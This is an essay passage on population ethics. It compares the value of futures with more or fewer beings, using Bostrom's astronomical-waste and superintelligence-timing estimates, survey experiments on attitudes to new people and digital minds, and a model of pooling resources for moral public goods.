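On a totalist view, however, no value would be lost if the 8 billion existing people could turn whole galaxies into their own wellbeing as efficiently as newcomers could. Bostrom (2003) takes this possibility seriously in *Astronomical Waste*. He notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of much more modest means, which suggests that extra resources soon stop helping. But advanced technology might let people greatly expand their mental capacities and prolong their lives indefinitely, and it isn't clear that the benefits would diminish sharply. If they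 do diminish, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note for very long lives, a small population of very long-lived people would miss most of the value.

### What delay costs

Resources also go to waste as stars burn with nobody there to use their light. Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own.

Bostrom starts with about 10¹³ stars in our local supercluster. A computing structure built around a star from designs that engineers had already sketched could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run about 10³⁸ human-like minds at once, so each century of delay in colonizing it would mean about 10³⁸ fewer human lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer per second of delay.

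His more cautious estimate leaves out digital minds. If an average star can sustain 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and more than ten trillion potential lives are lost with each second of delay. He also mentions a much higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but thinks it is a poor lower bound because it assumes that people could use all the lost energy, which no known technology comes close to allowing.

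Bostrom cares less about the exact figures than about how large they are, and he thinks the argument applies well beyond utilitarianism. It also applies for someone who values friendship, character or beauty, as long as she doesn't discount a person's good because many others exist or because it comes later. But on the existing-people standard, these lost lives count only to the extent that somebody alive wants them.

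### Counting people in economic growth

Births on Earth allow a more modest version of the same comparison. Economists normally measure growth per person, which leaves out the number of people who enjoy it. In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) recalculate growth as a totalist would, defining a country's welfare in a given year as its population multiplied by the wellbeing of an average person.

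One per cent more people raises this total by 1 per cent. One per cent more consumption for everyone raises it by less, because extra consumption does less good the more one already has. To put the two on one scale, the economists calculate *v*, the percentage rise in consumption that would be worth as much as a 1 per cent rise in population. Then:

welfare growth = *v* × population growth + growth in consumption per person

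They estimate *v* from the extra pay that workers demand for slightly more dangerous jobs. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses this extra pay to derive a value of 7.4 million dollars per life saved, at 2006 prices. A middle-aged American then had about 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth 185,000 dollars. Dividing that by consumption per person, 38,000 dollars, gives a *v* of about 4.9. In poorer countries *v* is lower, and the average for the world since 1960 is 2.7.

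Across 101 countries between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person grew by an average of 2.1 per cent a year, while welfare on the totalist measure, which also counts population, grew by 6.2 per cent. Over 59 years, those rates would multiply consumption per person by about 3.4 and totalist welfare by about 35.

The ranking of countries by growth rate changes as well. Consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but Japan's population grew by 30 per cent while Mexico's tripled. When Adhami and colleagues count population growth, Mexico climbs from the 36th percentile to the 88th, and Japan falls to the 32nd.

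Defenders of neutrality will object to how Adhami and colleagues estimate *v*. The estimate starts from what Americans would need in return for a shorter life, and the economists assume that people would need the same in return for an equal chance of never having been born. They defend this as a natural baseline, but defenders of neutrality reject the assumption that a year of life added by a birth is worth as much as a year added to a life already under way. The results show how much depends on this dispute but can't help settle it, as the economists accept. They also make no claim about whether birth rates are too low, since that would require estimating the effects of population on pollution and ideas. And they rely on totalism only for people who actually lived, not for enormous hypothetical populations.

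### Views on which less is lost

Many philosophers resist totalism because it implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a small population of very happy people. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Alternatives to totalism imply that less value is lost when only existing people's wishes are met, but they differ widely on how much less.

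On the average view, a population is better the higher its average wellbeing. On critical-level views, a life adds value to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive critical level, and subtracts value if it falls below that level. Suppose the 10 billion existing people are at level 80 in both S and L, and the critical level is 20. The table gives the value of S as a share of L's for different levels of the newcomers' wellbeing.

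| Newcomers' wellbeing | Totalism | Critical level of 20 | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.0% | 1.0% | S and L tie |
| 25 | 3.1% | 10.7% | S is better |
| 15 | 5.1% | S is better, and L is worse than extinction | S is better |

A critical level makes no difference when the newcomers are as well off as everyone else, because it subtracts the same 20 points from each person's welfare in both worlds. It matters when the newcomers' lives are only moderately good, so it does little to shrink the shortfall if creators can choose how well off newcomers will be.

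On the average view, having fewer people is not in itself a loss, although a future can still fall short if people could have been far happier. But the view has serious drawbacks. Adhami and colleagues point out that it implies it is good to remove people whose lives are worth living but below average. It also implies that adding a few tormented people can be better than adding a great many whose lives are slightly good.

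A compromise is to give population diminishing weight, for example by multiplying average wellbeing by the square root of the number of people. At equal wellbeing, S is then worth about 10 per cent of L, compared with about 1 per cent on totalism. But with any formula of this kind, adding people whose lives are only just worth living can make the world worse, even if nobody else is affected.

Bounded views, which limit how good a world can be, seem the most promising way to avoid enormous estimates of lost value. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a simplified comparison in which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on such views, but they think good futures are still not easy to reach on most versions.

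The effect of a ceiling on value depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which is probably vast and may contain many other civilisations, then humanity can change the total only by a tiny amount. Over such a small change, a curve that levels off is almost straight. Suppose that value follows the curve 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the quantity of good things, and that humanity could raise x by at most a millionth. Using half of the available resources would then achieve half of the possible gain, to within about one part in four million. This kind of bounded view is therefore linear in practice, and the ceiling does not remove the shortfall.

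The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, and be low enough for the common-sense utopia to come near it. Then we have to decide how good and bad things combine. If the total of good things has a ceiling and the total of bad things has a matching floor, one star system full of happy people gets more than halfway to the ceiling. But one star system full of misery, in an otherwise wonderful universe, also gets more than halfway to the floor and wipes out over half of the possible value.

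Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this result, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that the resulting view is easily satisfied. Oddly, though, on this view a universe with a million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of bad that exactly cancel would be no better than extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it a mostly great future.

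These objections are serious but not decisive, and someone who finds the common-sense utopia nearly as good as anything could be may prefer to live with them. Someone unsure which view is right could average across the views, but the answer depends heavily on how she puts them on a common scale.

### Space settlement and digital minds

The enormous numbers also rest on predictions. Moorhouse and MacAskill think settling other star systems looks feasible, and even likely if humanity survives. They define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes, so anyone who thinks settlement has less than a one in ten thousand chance should leave it out of the comparison. Other civilisations might also reach distant galaxies before us, which Bostrom gives as a reason for counting only the Virgo Supercluster.

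The second prediction is that digital minds would be conscious, or would at least have preferences that matter. Bostrom's estimates let us separate this prediction from the first. The table shows the hundred billion people of the common-sense utopia as a fraction of the number of people or minds that could exist at one time, assuming everyone is equally well off.

| Who can exist | One star | Virgo Supercluster |
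|---|---|---|
| Biological humans only | No shortfall | 10⁻¹² |
| Digital minds too | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻²⁷ |

If humans stay biological and live around only one star, the common-sense utopia has no shortfall in numbers, because its population already exceeds Bostrom's figure of 10 billion per star. Either settlement beyond the solar system or conscious digital minds would be enough on its own to make the shortfall enormous, so a totalist who doubts only one of them still has to deal with the other.

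Bostrom's figures for computing structures come from theoretical designs that nobody has built, and he assumes that a mind needs only as much computation as a brain performs. An error of a factor of a million would make little difference to the table, but if computation cannot produce consciousness, the bottom row would no longer apply.

### A tiny fraction of something vast

The common-sense utopia contains a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at any time. Its value of 5 × 10⁻²² is tiny only in comparison with the far greater value that was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that futures like this would be truly wonderful in absolute terms.

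Around the 1920s, as Moorhouse and MacAskill recount, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, the fraction of achievable value that a future of a fixed size would reach fell by the same factor, although the people in that future were no worse off. But someone who would have been delighted by the common-sense utopia before the discovery had no obvious reason to be disappointed by it afterwards.

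The fraction does matter when someone has to choose between gambles. If the common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.6 of the best feasible future, a 60 per cent chance of that future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than the utopia for certain. On totalism, with the numbers above, even a one in 100,000 chance would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that linear views can seem fanatical for this reason, and this is one of the main motives for adopting a bounded view. But people in the common-sense utopia already have almost everything they want for themselves, so the gamble would be far worse than keeping the utopia if only their self-regarding preferences counted.

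Nearly everyone alive today will die within a century whether or not humanity survives, so they have much less to lose by gambling with extinction than the inhabitants of a utopia would.

### Safety or speed

Bostrom has analysed how fast to develop advanced technology from both perspectives, with very different results. His 2003 paper concludes that a totalist should put safety ahead of speed whenever they conflict, even though it estimates that every second of delay loses at least ten trillion potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades loses only a tiny part of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculates that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

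The same paper considers a utilitarian who counts only existing people and those who will exist anyway. For her, extinction would mainly cut about 40 years from the lives of each of the roughly six billion people then alive, a great disaster but one comparable to poverty and disease. If she also thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that some of those people will survive to enjoy a vastly better future, reaching that future sooner becomes important, because they have to live long enough to see it. She then has to weigh their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe.

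Bostrom works out this balance in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. The life expectancy of about 1,400 years after a successful launch comes from a risk of death of about 0.07 per cent a year, since 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400. If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching now beats the 40 years that people would otherwise have left when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the prospect of life extension. If success added only 20 years, taking people from 40 to 60, the same calculation would put the threshold at 33 per cent.

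Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer, since launching now and never launching are not the only options. In his basic model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the fall in catastrophic risk outweighs the deaths from ordinary causes during that year. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, his formula gives the following results.

| Yearly reduction in remaining risk | Best waiting time | Risk at launch |
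|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if progress is very fast. In the second row, one more year of work would reduce the risk by nearly two percentage points. The 2003 paper's reasoning would justify a delay of almost 20 million years for that reduction. The people in the 2026 model would rather launch than wait, because about 2.5 per cent of them would die during that year.

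Most of Bostrom's refinements change the timing modestly. Valuing later years less generally favours a longer wait, while a large improvement in the quality of life favours a shorter one. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly to that stage and then being ready to pause for some months, or perhaps a few years. Good anti-ageing medicine from another source would change the timing more, because people who expected to live much longer anyway would lose less by waiting. He stresses that the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy, and he leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes possible future generations, for later work.

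Critics mainly target that restriction. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, sees it as a kind of deniability clause, which lets Bostrom present a reckless conclusion without taking responsibility for it. This seems a little harsh, since working out what a widely held view implies is ordinary philosophy, and Bostrom states in his subtitle that the paper concerns existing people. But Haggstrom's other complaints hold even if we care only about people alive today. He points out that Bostrom's models are based on wellbeing and mostly leave out people's preferences. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, and suggests that the concern of the old for the young and of the young for the old might roughly cancel out. Haggstrom replies that he cares about future generations, a preference the calculation leaves out. He also thinks that nobody should take such a step without the informed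 consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Another weakness of the models is that they assume a failed launch kills everyone, leaving out futures worse than death. Including those futures would make the gamble less attractive even to people who care only about themselves.

Haggstrom suspects that the average person would refuse the gamble on a thousand-year life even if the chance of catastrophe were only 1 per cent. He has no survey evidence, but ordinary caution about one's own lifespan would have trouble explaining such a refusal. Bostrom allows for caution by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before, and he sets the strength of this effect at 0.26, a figure from health economics. In his simplest model, this lowers the acceptable risk from 97 to about 93 per cent. The figure would have to rise to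 about 0.97 before people refused a 10 per cent risk. Many of those who refuse may not believe they would get the extra centuries, and others may want humanity to go on after them.

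## How much do existing people want new beings to exist?

Existing people might favour newcomers because they want humanity to go on, want children of their own, or want there to be as many happy beings as possible. The existing-people standard counts newcomers only through what existing people want, so it matters which of these wishes people have and how easily each can be met. A couple who want two children are content with two, and someone who wants humanity to survive should be content with a secure population of a few billion. Only the wish for as many happy beings as possible still gives a reason to move from world S to world L, with its trillion newcomers, and then to an even larger world.

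### Children, and the survival of humanity

Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that the United States would now have over a billion people if American women had kept having at least four children each. The average fell below four in the late nineteenth century. Americans have since become many times richer, and they have fewer children.

Birth rates reflect the cost and work of raising children, so they're a poor guide to how many children people would want if raising them were easy. But if couples want more children than they have, they probably want only one or two more. If the 10 billion people in S formed 5 billion couples, and every couple wanted two more children, satisfying them all would add 10 billion people, or 1 per cent of the newcomers in L.

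Wanting a child is also largely a wish about one's own life. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* discusses Broome's example of a couple who stay childless because they expect their own lives to go better that way. Many people think the couple do nothing wrong, and that the happiness their child would have had gives them no moral reason at all to have one.

Most respondents to a survey by the economist Dean Spears seem to think that a possible child's happiness matters morally. Spears asked them about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) report in *Population ethical intuitions* that nearly 75 per cent thought it morally relevant if the child's life would be full of happiness, and also if it would be full of suffering. Only 15 per cent thought that the suffering mattered and the happiness didn't. Aaron (2022) replies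 that confounding factors make the study invalid. For example, a happy child is usually a joy to its parents, so respondents who called the child's happiness relevant may have been thinking of the parents.

The wish for humanity to continue is harder to measure, partly because it's mixed up with the wish not to die in a catastrophe. MacAskill (2025) thinks most people care much more about avoiding near-term catastrophe than about long-term flourishing, both out of self-interest and on their moral views, though this is his observation and not a survey result. In their experiments, Caviola and colleagues asked participants for the ideal size of a civilisation in which everyone is unhappy. The median answer was 100, though one would expect zero. The psychologists suggest that some participants may value humanity's continued existence for its own sake, in which case a small population seems to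 be enough to satisfy that wish.

### Adding happy strangers

The best evidence on whether people want happy strangers to exist comes from the same nine experiments, with 5,776 American participants recruited online. Two of the experiments test neutrality. In the first, 157 participants imagined a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, at level 0 on a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss). They then rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person in it, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better).

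Participants gave an average rating of 5.06 to adding someone at +100 and 3.08 to adding someone at −100. On average, they thought a new happy person made the world better by about as much as a new miserable person made it worse. These judgments conflict with both neutrality and the procreation asymmetry.

A follow-up with 369 people found the same symmetry, and that the size of the existing population matters. A new happy person scored 5.64 in an empty world and 4.74 in a world that already held 10 billion neutral people. Fewer than 2 per cent of participants said the questions made no sense to them or that they didn't know the answer.

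Philosophers often present neutrality as the intuitive view, and these experiments are a real problem for that claim. They are much weaker evidence that existing people want L. Participants can judge that a world is better without giving anything up for it, and a rating of 4.74 is less than one step above "equally good". Applying the existing-people standard requires knowing how strongly people want the extra person compared with other things they want, which the experiments didn't measure.

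A third experiment asked 789 people to rate which of two civilisations they would prefer to come into existence, with ratings above 4 favouring the larger one. One civilisation was ten times larger than the other. Half the participants were told that everyone in both was equally happy, and the other half that everyone was equally unhappy. Caviola and colleagues also told participants that each civilisation had several Earth-like planets and that neither would run short of resources or suffer from overpopulation.

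| Happy civilisations compared | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 |
| 1 million or 10 million people | 4.33 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion people | 3.71 |

The preference for more happy people weakened as the numbers grew, and at a billion it reversed slightly. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. The instructions didn't specify whether other human populations existed elsewhere, so this answer doesn't show that participants wanted to shrink humanity. Some participants also said they worried about crowding, although they had accepted that there would be none. Still, if people wanted as many happy beings as possible, their preference should not have weakened between a thousand people and a billion.

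An earlier study by Spears, which Caviola and colleagues also describe, comes closest to asking people to choose between S and L. Participants ranked populations of "10 billion" and "many more" people. Of these participants, 46 per cent ranked the larger population higher when everyone led an excellent life, and 35 per cent did when everyone led a good life. Worries about overpopulation probably lowered both figures. These results fit Moorhouse and MacAskill's suspicion that most people don't want greater scale for its own sake, but only just, since 46 per cent is nearly half.

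People also seem to want newcomers only if the newcomers would be very happy. Participants slightly preferred a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 to one of a billion people at +50, even though the larger one has half a million times as much total happiness. In another experiment, they tended to prefer 1,000 people at +100 to the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at +10, although the people at +10 had lives worth living and would never have met the others. World L avoids this difficulty because its newcomers are as contented as everyone else.

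It is harder to guarantee that none of the trillion would be miserable. When told that happiness and unhappiness were equally intense, participants said that on average about 62 per cent of a population had to be happy for its existence to be better than nothing. When the extremes were falling in love and being tortured, they wanted about 75 per cent. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, cites another study by Caviola, which asked when people would press a button to create a new world. Participants in that study wanted roughly 100 happy people for every unhappy one, or about 99 per cent. People seem to demand a much higher share of happy people when they have to create the world themselves.

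The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess *Population ethical intuitions*. Reinstein, who summarised their reports, calls the work a strong start but wants follow-up studies before anyone draws confident conclusions about what people in general think. In *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), an anonymous evaluator objects that the utilitarian framework leaves out much of what makes human lives go well, while accepting that the data show ordinary people resisting purely arithmetical approaches to population. That last point seems right to me-

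 and the fading preference for larger civilisations is the clearest example of it.

### Digital minds

If most new beings would be digital, people's views of digital minds matter more than their views of extra humans, and surveys on the two have found opposite attitudes.

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,099 American adults in late 2024 for *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. Of those with an opinion, 66 per cent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. Support in the same survey series was 58 per cent in 2021 and 62 per cent in 2023. In a parallel sample from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, support was 57 per cent, and the two samples differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions. These differences are a reason to be cautious about the population experiments too, since Caviola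 and colleagues recruited all their participants through Prolific and a similar platform.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers and found less hostility (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public agree | Public disagree | Researchers agree | Researchers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
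| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 31% | 17% | 59% |
| Governments should ban it | 31% | 41% | not reported here | 66% |

Some of the difference between the two surveys probably comes from how the researchers counted responses. Pauketat and her co-authors leave out people with no opinion and count anyone who agrees even somewhat as agreeing. Among members of the public who took a side in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 57 per cent think developers should never build such systems and 43 per cent want a government ban.

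Neither survey asked about minds like the newcomers in L, who are certain to be happy and harmless. Fear explains at least part of the opposition, since 59 per cent of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. Someone could support a ban for that reason and still be glad to learn that a distant galaxy was full of happy digital minds. But there's little sign of enthusiasm. Both the public and the researchers were divided over whether to protect the welfare of such systems for their own sake. Support for protecting them was much lower than for animals, and closer to the level for businesses.

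More recent polling is about whether AI systems should have rights, not whether they should be created. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 2,585 people, 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool, and 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) expect the public to be deeply divided over whether digital minds exist and whether they deserve protection from harm.

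### What abundance changes

Even a weak wish for new beings to exist could have large effects if people became rich enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill set out the argument in *Convergence and Compromise*. Most people's wishes for themselves saturate quickly, while their wishes for others saturate slowly or not at all. While people are poor, they spend nearly everything on themselves. Once they have what they want, another dollar does almost nothing for them, and it is better spent on even a faint wish to do good. After advanced AI automates the economy, decision-makers could be millions or even billions of times richer than we are.

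Suppose Farah's wealth rises from $100,000 to $10 billion. She spends *c* on herself and gives *g* to create happy new beings. How she divides the money depends on how the strength of each desire changes as *c* and *g* increase.

Suppose Farah's wants are logarithmic in *c*, the money she spends on herself, and linear in *g*, the money she gives for newcomers. She maximises *a* ln(*c*) + *bg*, where *a* and *b* measure the strength of the two wants. Another dollar for herself is worth *a*/*c* to her, which falls as she gets richer, while another dollar for newcomers is always worth *b*. If the two are equal when *c* is $100,000, every dollar she has above that is worth more to her if she gives it away. With $10 billion, she keeps $100,000 and gives away 99.999 per cent.

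Suppose instead that her wish for newcomers is logarithmic too, so that she maximises *a* ln(*c*) + *b* ln(*g*). She then splits her money between herself and newcomers in the ratio *a* to *b*, so she gives the same share however rich she is. If her wants for herself are 19 times as strong as her wish for newcomers, she gives 5 per cent, which is $5,000 at the start and $500 million at the end.

If her wants for herself and for newcomers are both linear, each extra dollar for herself is always worth *a* to her, and each extra dollar for newcomers is always worth *b*. If *a* is even slightly larger than *b*, she gives nothing at any level of wealth.

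The last column below adds an intermediate case, in which her wish for newcomers grows with the square root of what she gives. Each further amount she gives adds less to it, but the decline is slower than for a logarithmic want. I set the wish's strength so that she starts by giving 5 per cent.

| Farah's wealth | Logarithmic for herself, linear for newcomers | Logarithmic for both | Linear for both, stronger for herself | Logarithmic for herself, square root for newcomers |
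|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| $1 million | 90% | 5% | 0% | 28% |
| $10 million | 99% | 5% | 0% | 66% |
| $1 billion | 99.99% | 5% | 0% | 96% |
| $10 billion | 99.999% | 5% | 0% | 99% |

When Farah's wish for newcomers is linear and her wants for herself are logarithmic, the strength of the wish hardly affects the share of her $10 billion that she gives away. If it were a thousand times weaker, she would keep $100 million instead of $100,000, and would still give away 99 per cent. The square-root column shows that the wish doesn't have to be linear, as long as it diminishes more slowly than her other wants. A poor person with these preferences may look indifferent to newcomers, because at $10,000 another dollar for herself is worth ten times as much to her as a dollar for them.

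In the experiments, participants' preference for the larger of two happy civilisations weakened with scale and then reversed. This suggests that the average participant's wish for new beings also levels off as their number grows. But the average can hide a minority whose wish grows almost in proportion to that number, and these people would give away most of what they own to create more beings, even if nobody else gave anything. How much more they could achieve by acting together with others is a separate question.

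### Wants that money never satisfies

The argument also assumes that people eventually stop wanting more for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this need not be true of everyone. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more and more shrines to themselves even though they know the shrines benefit nobody.

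A totalist would regret some of these more than others. Copies of Farah are new beings, and if they are blissful, their wellbeing counts in full. Her extra thousand years count too. Satisfying these wants might waste some resources, because copies of Farah are unlikely to be the happiest beings anyone could make, but it would close much of the gap between S and L without requiring any concern for others. The shrines and the collected galaxies are far worse on a totalist view, since they use the same resources and make nobody better off.

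The desire for status also has no natural limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people who want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rivals have. If two rivals each double their spending, neither gets ahead, and both still want to spend more. Such a contest could use up any amount of wealth without making either rival more satisfied, so it is wasteful even on the existing-people standard.

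Present-day giving is a rough test. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion in total. At a real return of 5 per cent, this would yield $800 billion a year without reducing the principal. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is around 6 per cent of this estimated income and 0.3 per cent of their wealth. Across the population, richer people don't give a noticeably larger share than others, and within rich countries they may give a smaller one. This looks much more like Farah's fixed share than the 99.99 per cent she would give from a billion dollars if her wish were linear.

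The test has weaknesses. The 5 per cent return is an assumption, some billionaires plan to give most of their money later, and many hold their wealth in companies they want to control. Their giving also goes to all kinds of causes, and nobody can yet pay to create a happy digital mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill say only that the figure is weak evidence that much greater wealth won't raise the share people give. They still expect abundance to shift resources towards altruistic ends, but don't think it is a strong reason to expect most resources to go there.

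Altruistic spending need not go to newcomers. In S, existing people already have everything they want for themselves, so the wish to help them is satisfied. The remaining wishes might be religious or ideological, or for untouched nature on as many planets as possible. People who want a ban on sentient AI also have a wish about newcomers. If some of them would spend resources to keep each additional galaxy free of digital minds, abundance would strengthen that wish just as it strengthens Farah's.

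## Could weak wishes for new beings direct most resources if people pooled them?

Farah decided alone how much to give. When her wants for herself and for newcomers were both linear, and her wants for herself were slightly stronger, she gave nothing at any level of wealth. Suppose ten million people share her preferences. Each would still rather spend a dollar on herself than on newcomers, but would gladly give up a dollar if all the others did the same, because ten million dollars would then go to newcomers for the one dollar she gave up.

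### Goods that nobody will fund alone

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, as street lighting does. Each person does best by letting others pay, which economists call free riding, so people tend to spend less on public goods than they would all like. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Anyone who wants factory farming to end gets that wish when it ends, whoever paid for it.

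People can sometimes charge for a public good. Harbour fees may once have paid for lighthouses, because ships using the harbour benefited most from the light. But nobody can charge people for the fact that a distant civilisation is flourishing.

MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor trace the idea to the economist Milton Friedman in *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), published by Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman wrote that poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. He thought that everyone might be willing to contribute if assured that everyone else would, but not otherwise. Public pressure could provide that assurance in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one.

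The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the problem its present name in *Moral public goods* (2020). He imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants, where each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. Everyone's welfare is logarithmic in income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he values giving a peasant a dollar only a hundredth as much as keeping it. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants receive a thousand dollars, which he values ten times as much as the dollar he pays. He would therefore vote for the tax even though he would not donate on his own.

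Christiano was arguing against David Friedman, who had claimed that if nearly everyone wants to feed the hungry, someone kind will do it without the state.

### Ten billion people and 100 trillion dollars

Forethought applies this reasoning to a future in which people can create new beings. In its main example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion equally, so each has $10,000 to spend on three things:

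- Basics are things like food, shelter and luxuries for her own body. Her wish for them is diminishing.
- Copies are simulations of herself. Her wish for them is linear.
- The shared good is something that everyone values, such as new civilisations full of joy, connection and adventure. She values each dollar that goes to it equally, whoever spends it.

Nobody cares about anyone else's basics or copies. If a person spends *x* on basics and *y* on copies, and everybody together spends *g* on the shared good, her satisfaction is

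*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Suppose first that she acts alone. A dollar spent on copies always adds 0.025. A dollar spent on the shared good adds 5 trillionths, which is 5 billion times less, so she never buys any. A dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches $400. She therefore spends $400 on basics and the other $9,600 on copies. Across 10 billion people, that comes to $4 trillion for basics, $96 trillion for copies and nothing for the shared good.

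Now suppose everyone agrees to contribute the same amount. Each dollar she contributes then brings $10 billion to the shared good, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her satisfaction. This is twice what a dollar spent on copies adds, so she buys no copies. She also cuts her spending on basics to $100, the point at which the satisfaction from another dollar, 1/(2√*x*), falls to 0.05, and contributes the remaining $9,900. In total, people spend $1 trillion on basics and $99 trillion on the shared good.

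Putting these amounts into the formula shows both why people would want the agreement and why it is hard to keep.

| What people do | Her satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Everyone buys basics and copies | 260 |
| Everyone pools | 505 |
| Everyone else pools, but she buys basics and copies | 755 |
| She contributes $9,900 and nobody else does | About 10 |

Pooling nearly doubles everyone's satisfaction. But whatever the others do, she gains 250 by keeping her own money out of it.

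If we add up satisfaction across the people alive now, the existing-people standard ranks the pooled outcome first, without counting anybody new or changing what anybody wants. Individual spending is a poor guide to how much this standard favours newcomers, because a person acting alone ignores the satisfaction her contribution gives to everyone else who shares the wish.

### How many people must join

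If *N* people pool their money, each dollar a participant contributes adds *N* × 5 × 10⁻¹² to her satisfaction. A dollar spent on copies adds 0.025, so pooling is better only if *N* is more than 5 billion. With 4 billion participants, a pooled dollar adds 0.02, and they all do better buying copies. With 6 billion, it adds 0.03, and each participant keeps about $278 for basics and contributes the rest. Spending on the shared good therefore jumps from zero to about 97 per cent of the participants' money once the group exceeds 5 billion.

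More generally, let *m* be how much a person values a dollar spent on the shared good, as a fraction of how much she values a dollar spent on her own linear wants. Pooling can work only if at least 1/*m* people take part. The best guess in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, a follow-up from April 2026, is that *m* lies between one in a million and 1, in which case a million participants would be enough. Wishes much weaker than one in a million may be hard to distinguish from no wish at all, though the earlier article treats ratios of a few billion to one as somewhat plausible.

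These ranges are guesses, but the threshold matters a great deal. Forty-six per cent of Spears's participants favoured a larger population with excellent lives. If the same share of the model's 10 billion people did, 4.6 billion would want the shared good, slightly fewer than needed. But if each of them valued it at a millionth as much as copies, there would be 4,600 times as many participants as needed.

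### Other kinds of preferences

Pooling has such a large effect in this example partly because people's wishes for copies and for the shared good are both linear. Forethought checks several alternatives. Applying its formulas to the same 10 billion people and $100 trillion gives the spending on the shared good shown below. The figures in every row but the top one were chosen for illustration.

| Preferences | One person owns everything | Equal shares, no pooling | Equal shares, pooling |
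|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's main example | $0 | $0 | $99 trillion |
| Square root of own spending, plus 0.00001 times the square root of shared spending | $10,000 | Under one cent | $50 trillion |
| No use for more than $1,000 of one's own, and a very weak wish for the shared good | All but $1,000 | $90 trillion | $90 trillion |
| A fixed 5 per cent of one's budget for the shared good | $5 trillion | $5 trillion | $5 trillion |

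In the square-root case, a sole owner of all the wealth gives more to the shared good than 10 billion owners acting separately. She has spent so much on herself that another dollar does little for her, while each of them still has plenty of use for a dollar. If the 10 billion pool their money, however, they give more than she would. Spreading wealth widely therefore helps the shared good only if people can also coordinate.

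When people have no use for more than $1,000 of their own, a sole owner gives more to the shared good than 10 billion owners do, even if they pool their money. The wish for the shared good in this row is so weak that each person keeps $1,000 for herself before giving anything, whether or not the others will match her. But the sole owner's advantage is limited to the $10 trillion that the others keep for themselves, and it would be negligible if the total were a million times larger. Concentrating wealth would also be dangerous. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, MacAskill argues that any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views, and that past dictators were far worse than people picked at random.

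Fixed shares are the most serious problem because they match how people give today. Forethought notes that people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. Farah also gave a fixed share when both her wants were logarithmic. Even if pooling multiplies the effect of each dollar she gives by 10 billion, that only adds a constant to the logarithm, so the best way to split her money stays the same.

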